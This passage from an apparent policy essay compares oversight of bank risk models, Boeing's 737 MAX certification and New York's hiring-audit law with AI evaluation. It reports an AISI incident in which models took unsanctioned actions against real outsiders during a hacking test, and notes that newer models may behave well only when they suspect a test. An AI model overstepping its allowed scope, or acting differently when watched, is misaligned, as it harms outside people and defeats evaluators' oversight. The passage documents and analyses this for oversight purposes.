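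Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig could see more because they used loan data from across Germany. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, they found that banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, even though the models rated them as less risky. This suggests the banks knew about the risk and left it out of the figures they gave supervisors.

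A bank whose models pass review can also fail for another reason. In June 2007 the UK's financial regulator allowed the mortgage bank Northern Rock to use its own models. Expecting to need less capital as a result, the bank raised its interim dividend by 30% in July. By September it had run out of funding, which the approved models did not measure, and needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

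Bank supervisors did get better at checking banks' risk models. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. It found that differences between their estimates could move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%. The European Central Bank then carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks and found thousands of shortcomings. Its review added about €275 billion to the risk-weighted assets used to set the banks' capital requirements. At a capital requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion more capital. The review took around five years, and the central bank could demand whatever records it wanted.

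The Basel Committee also decided to rely less on the models. Under reforms it agreed in 2017, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The floor limits how much harm a wrong model can do, even if no supervisor finds the error.

The incentive problem also applies to AI-assisted approvals. A lender that reports how many errors its reviewers catch has a reason to report a high number, and a regulator that sees only that lender's records may not be able to disprove it. The regulator could also apply the Basel Committee's comparison by giving the same 1,000 old files to several lenders' agents and investigating the outliers. But the agent is harder to check than a Basel II model in one respect, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, while the lender never learns whether a reminder would have worked as well as a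 freeze.

### Boeing's work for its own regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that an airliner's design is safe, but it can delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

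The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing and had delegated 79 by November 2016. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, but made it much more powerful in 2016. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

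House of Representatives investigators found that Boeing also withheld a test result. The company assumed pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots took more than ten. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to independently assess whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

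The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew more, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, which no pilot could have worked out. But it let the aircraft keep flying, with new instructions to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had found the danger, but its response failed to prevent a second crash less than five months after the first.

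In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that move flight controls without the pilot's input. It also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, limits what the agency can delegate for novel and critical features, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

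An expert panel that the act created reported in February 2024 that, even after the reforms, Boeing's structure left room for retaliation against employees who did the FAA's work. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, later told senators that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off" and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built aircraft, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

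The 737 MAX case bears on AI mostly by analogy. It shows that formal authority is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what to ask about. It doesn't show that regulators can't evaluate advanced AI systems, because MCAS was fairly simple software that the FAA's engineers could have understood from a full description.

The FAA's engineers were assessing a version of MCAS that Boeing had already changed. A bank's validator would be in the same position if she approved an agent that drafted reminders and a vendor update then let it propose freezes. She would need to hear about every change in what the agent can do, not only those the vendor considers important.

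### Bias audits in New York

New York City's hiring law covers a situation much closer to an AI-assisted approval. A recruiter uses a score to help decide whom to interview, and can't tell from one application whether the score favours men. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) therefore requires employers to have such tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

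The auditor compares selection rates between groups, which no recruiter could do from the day's applications. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor makes similar comparisons by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex.

The ratio can still mislead, because the city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the 2,000 applicants came in equal numbers from two employers, each with 500 men and 500 women. One selected 150 men and 90 women, for a ratio of 0.6, and the other selected 150 of each, for a ratio of 1. The combined ratio would be 0.8, which would hide the problem at the first employer. These audits also don't test whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. The law lets an employer keep using a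 tool with a bad ratio as long as it publishes the result.

Few employers have published the required documents. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters make the decisions, much as a lender can avoid Europe's rules on automated decisions by citing its human reviewer.

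For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that auditors also had serious difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools. They also found disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city agency that enforces the law had trouble noticing that audits were missing. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the agency and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and that the Comptroller's auditors identified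 17 it had overlooked.

If all 17 were real violations, the agency caught about one in 18, which is much worse than the loan reviewer's one in three. The comparison is loose because the agency was looking for missing documents, not bad decisions, though missing documents should have been easier to find. Complaints were little help, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them.

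Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. They also note that the agency's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate. An agency that only confirms that an audit exists would accept the combined ratio of 0.8 without asking about the employer whose ratio is 0.6.

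This case suggests that simple statistics can reveal a disparity in lending that no approver could see, so it makes sense to move this check to an auditor. But a law may produce few audits if it relies on lenders to decide whether they need one and on an understaffed or inexperienced agency to notice when an audit is missing. The Comptroller's work is more encouraging because it shows that a second checker can expose a weak first check by repeating part of it.

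### A public institute investigates its own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more technical expertise than a city consumer agency. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

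In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, models took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions and attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm.

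AISI had complete records of the runs but did not watch the runs closely enough as they happened. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. It then reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert readers, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. AISI also found that it had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, and that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

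A public body with skilled staff had therefore made a mistake much like the lender's. It kept using an arrangement that had worked for weaker systems.

In October, AISI published a deeper investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before a key moment, edited facts in it, and let the model continue in a simulation. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225 simulated continuations per model. They also asked the models direct questions about the same situation. This let them test how specific information affected what a model did, which nobody could have learned by reading the original record.

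The incident was not a fluke. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models the researchers tested, from two developers, made similar attempts at least occasionally. The researchers also found that a model's answers to direct questions could be a poor guide to its conduct, so an evaluator who only interviewed the model would have been misled.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish why it happened. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was invalid, but they did not know enough about Anthropic's training process to test this. Much of their evidence also came from the models' own written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

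The evaluators also could not tell whether newer models were safer. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 made the most serious kind of attempt in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, and may have behaved well for that reason rather than because they were safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

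A different test of the same model gave a much less reassuring result. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios and measures, so both results can be correct. But a regulator that had seen only AISI's 0.3% might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

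*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when a system completes a task in a test, the evaluator knows for certain that it can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far the result applies in other contexts. A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one.

### What the institute still needed from the developer

AISI could not have done the investigation without Anthropic. The two organisations agreed to let a few researchers at each read the full transcripts and a larger group see redacted versions. AISI also had access to the models' full written reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's findings.

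AISI also depended on Anthropic for its tools. It ran its simulations with its own version of a testing program that Anthropic had published, and used Claude Opus 5, one of the Anthropic models under investigation, to run the scenarios and classify the results. This may not have biased the findings, and AISI's staff checked some of the material themselves. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to share errors, so a model from another developer would have been a useful second classifier.

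Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to eWeek and Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model appears in the October results, so AISI did test it later, but too late to inform the decision to release it.

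AISI was also investigating itself, which gave it a reason to emphasise the model's failings over its own. It published its mistakes anyway and is sharing the transcripts with METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent review.

The institute changed its own practice too. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, searched nearly four million messages from past tests for similar behaviour. By October it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

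Järviniemi and colleagues studied hacking challenges and caution that they have no evidence about how far their findings apply elsewhere. An auditor couldn't apply their rates to a lending agent but could use their method. The auditor could take 1,000 of the lender's old files, change only the borrower's name from one that sounds female to one that sounds male, and see how often the agent's proposal changes. This would test directly for the gender guess that the reviewer can't see. It would miss guesses based on addresses unless the auditor varied those too, and it requires the same model version and instructions that produced the original proposals. If the vendor won't supply them, the auditor is in much the same position as AISI was with Anthropic's training data.

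### Searching records that nobody could read

Organisations can also search far more records than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. All of these incidents occurred in tests that a different partner had built, so they are separate from AISI's. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to the discovery of three incidents.

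The scan had missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. So the outside evaluator's involvement helped uncover a case before the evaluator had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. At ten minutes per flagged transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 1.5 million hours, which is more than a year's work for 750 people. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

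Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but the search's true catch rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Its designers knew what those four looked like, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of incident. It also relied on Claude to review the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic could have learned more by planting a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

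The lender has only 75,000 proposals a year, so it could run a search like this at little expense. For instance, it could look for every freeze on an account where a payment attempt had failed, which would find the borrower whose transfers bounced after she changed banks. But someone has to think of the pattern first. The reviewer and the borrowers are good sources of ideas, so the lender has reason to keep listening to both even if it moves the checking elsewhere.

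### Building the expertise

Several of these checkers had legal authority but not enough knowledge to use it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that legitimacy and the practical ability to inspect, contest and enforce are separate requirements, and that a state needs both. For example, a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether it has complied. New York's agency had clear authority over employers but little ability to check them. AISI, by contrast, has strong technical skills but no power to demand a model.

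Governments are trying to build the missing ability to check AI systems. In July 2026 an international network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on evaluating advanced AI, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October AISI set out plans to develop technical standards with AI companies, though it stresses in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on them. Shared methods should help smaller institutes, but they won't give anyone access to a model that its developer withholds.

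Bank supervisors already have that access, at least to the banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions mostly concern cyberattacks and financial stability, so a bank could answer them well and still freeze the wrong accounts.

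The questions for state bank examiners that Pape described may matter more for ordinary lending. The state supervisors' umbrella group published them in September 2026, along with a list of documents to request. Some state-supervised banks are small and may lack the staff to test an AI system. Having common questions gives an examiner without AI training somewhere to start, and may prompt banks to collect the answers before anyone asks. The questions also partly make up for the exclusion of generative AI from the federal guidance on models.

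How well outside checking works depends largely on whether examiners can judge the answers they get. The lender could truthfully say that a trained person reviews every proposed freeze. An examiner who doubted this answer could re-examine 50 approved actions at ten minutes each, but this would take more than eight hours and, at the illustrative error rate, would find no errors about half the time. The examiner could instead ask how many proposals the agent makes in a day, how many people review them and how long they work. If 300 proposals share eight hours of review time, each gets about a minute and a half, which an examiner can calculate without any knowledge of AI.
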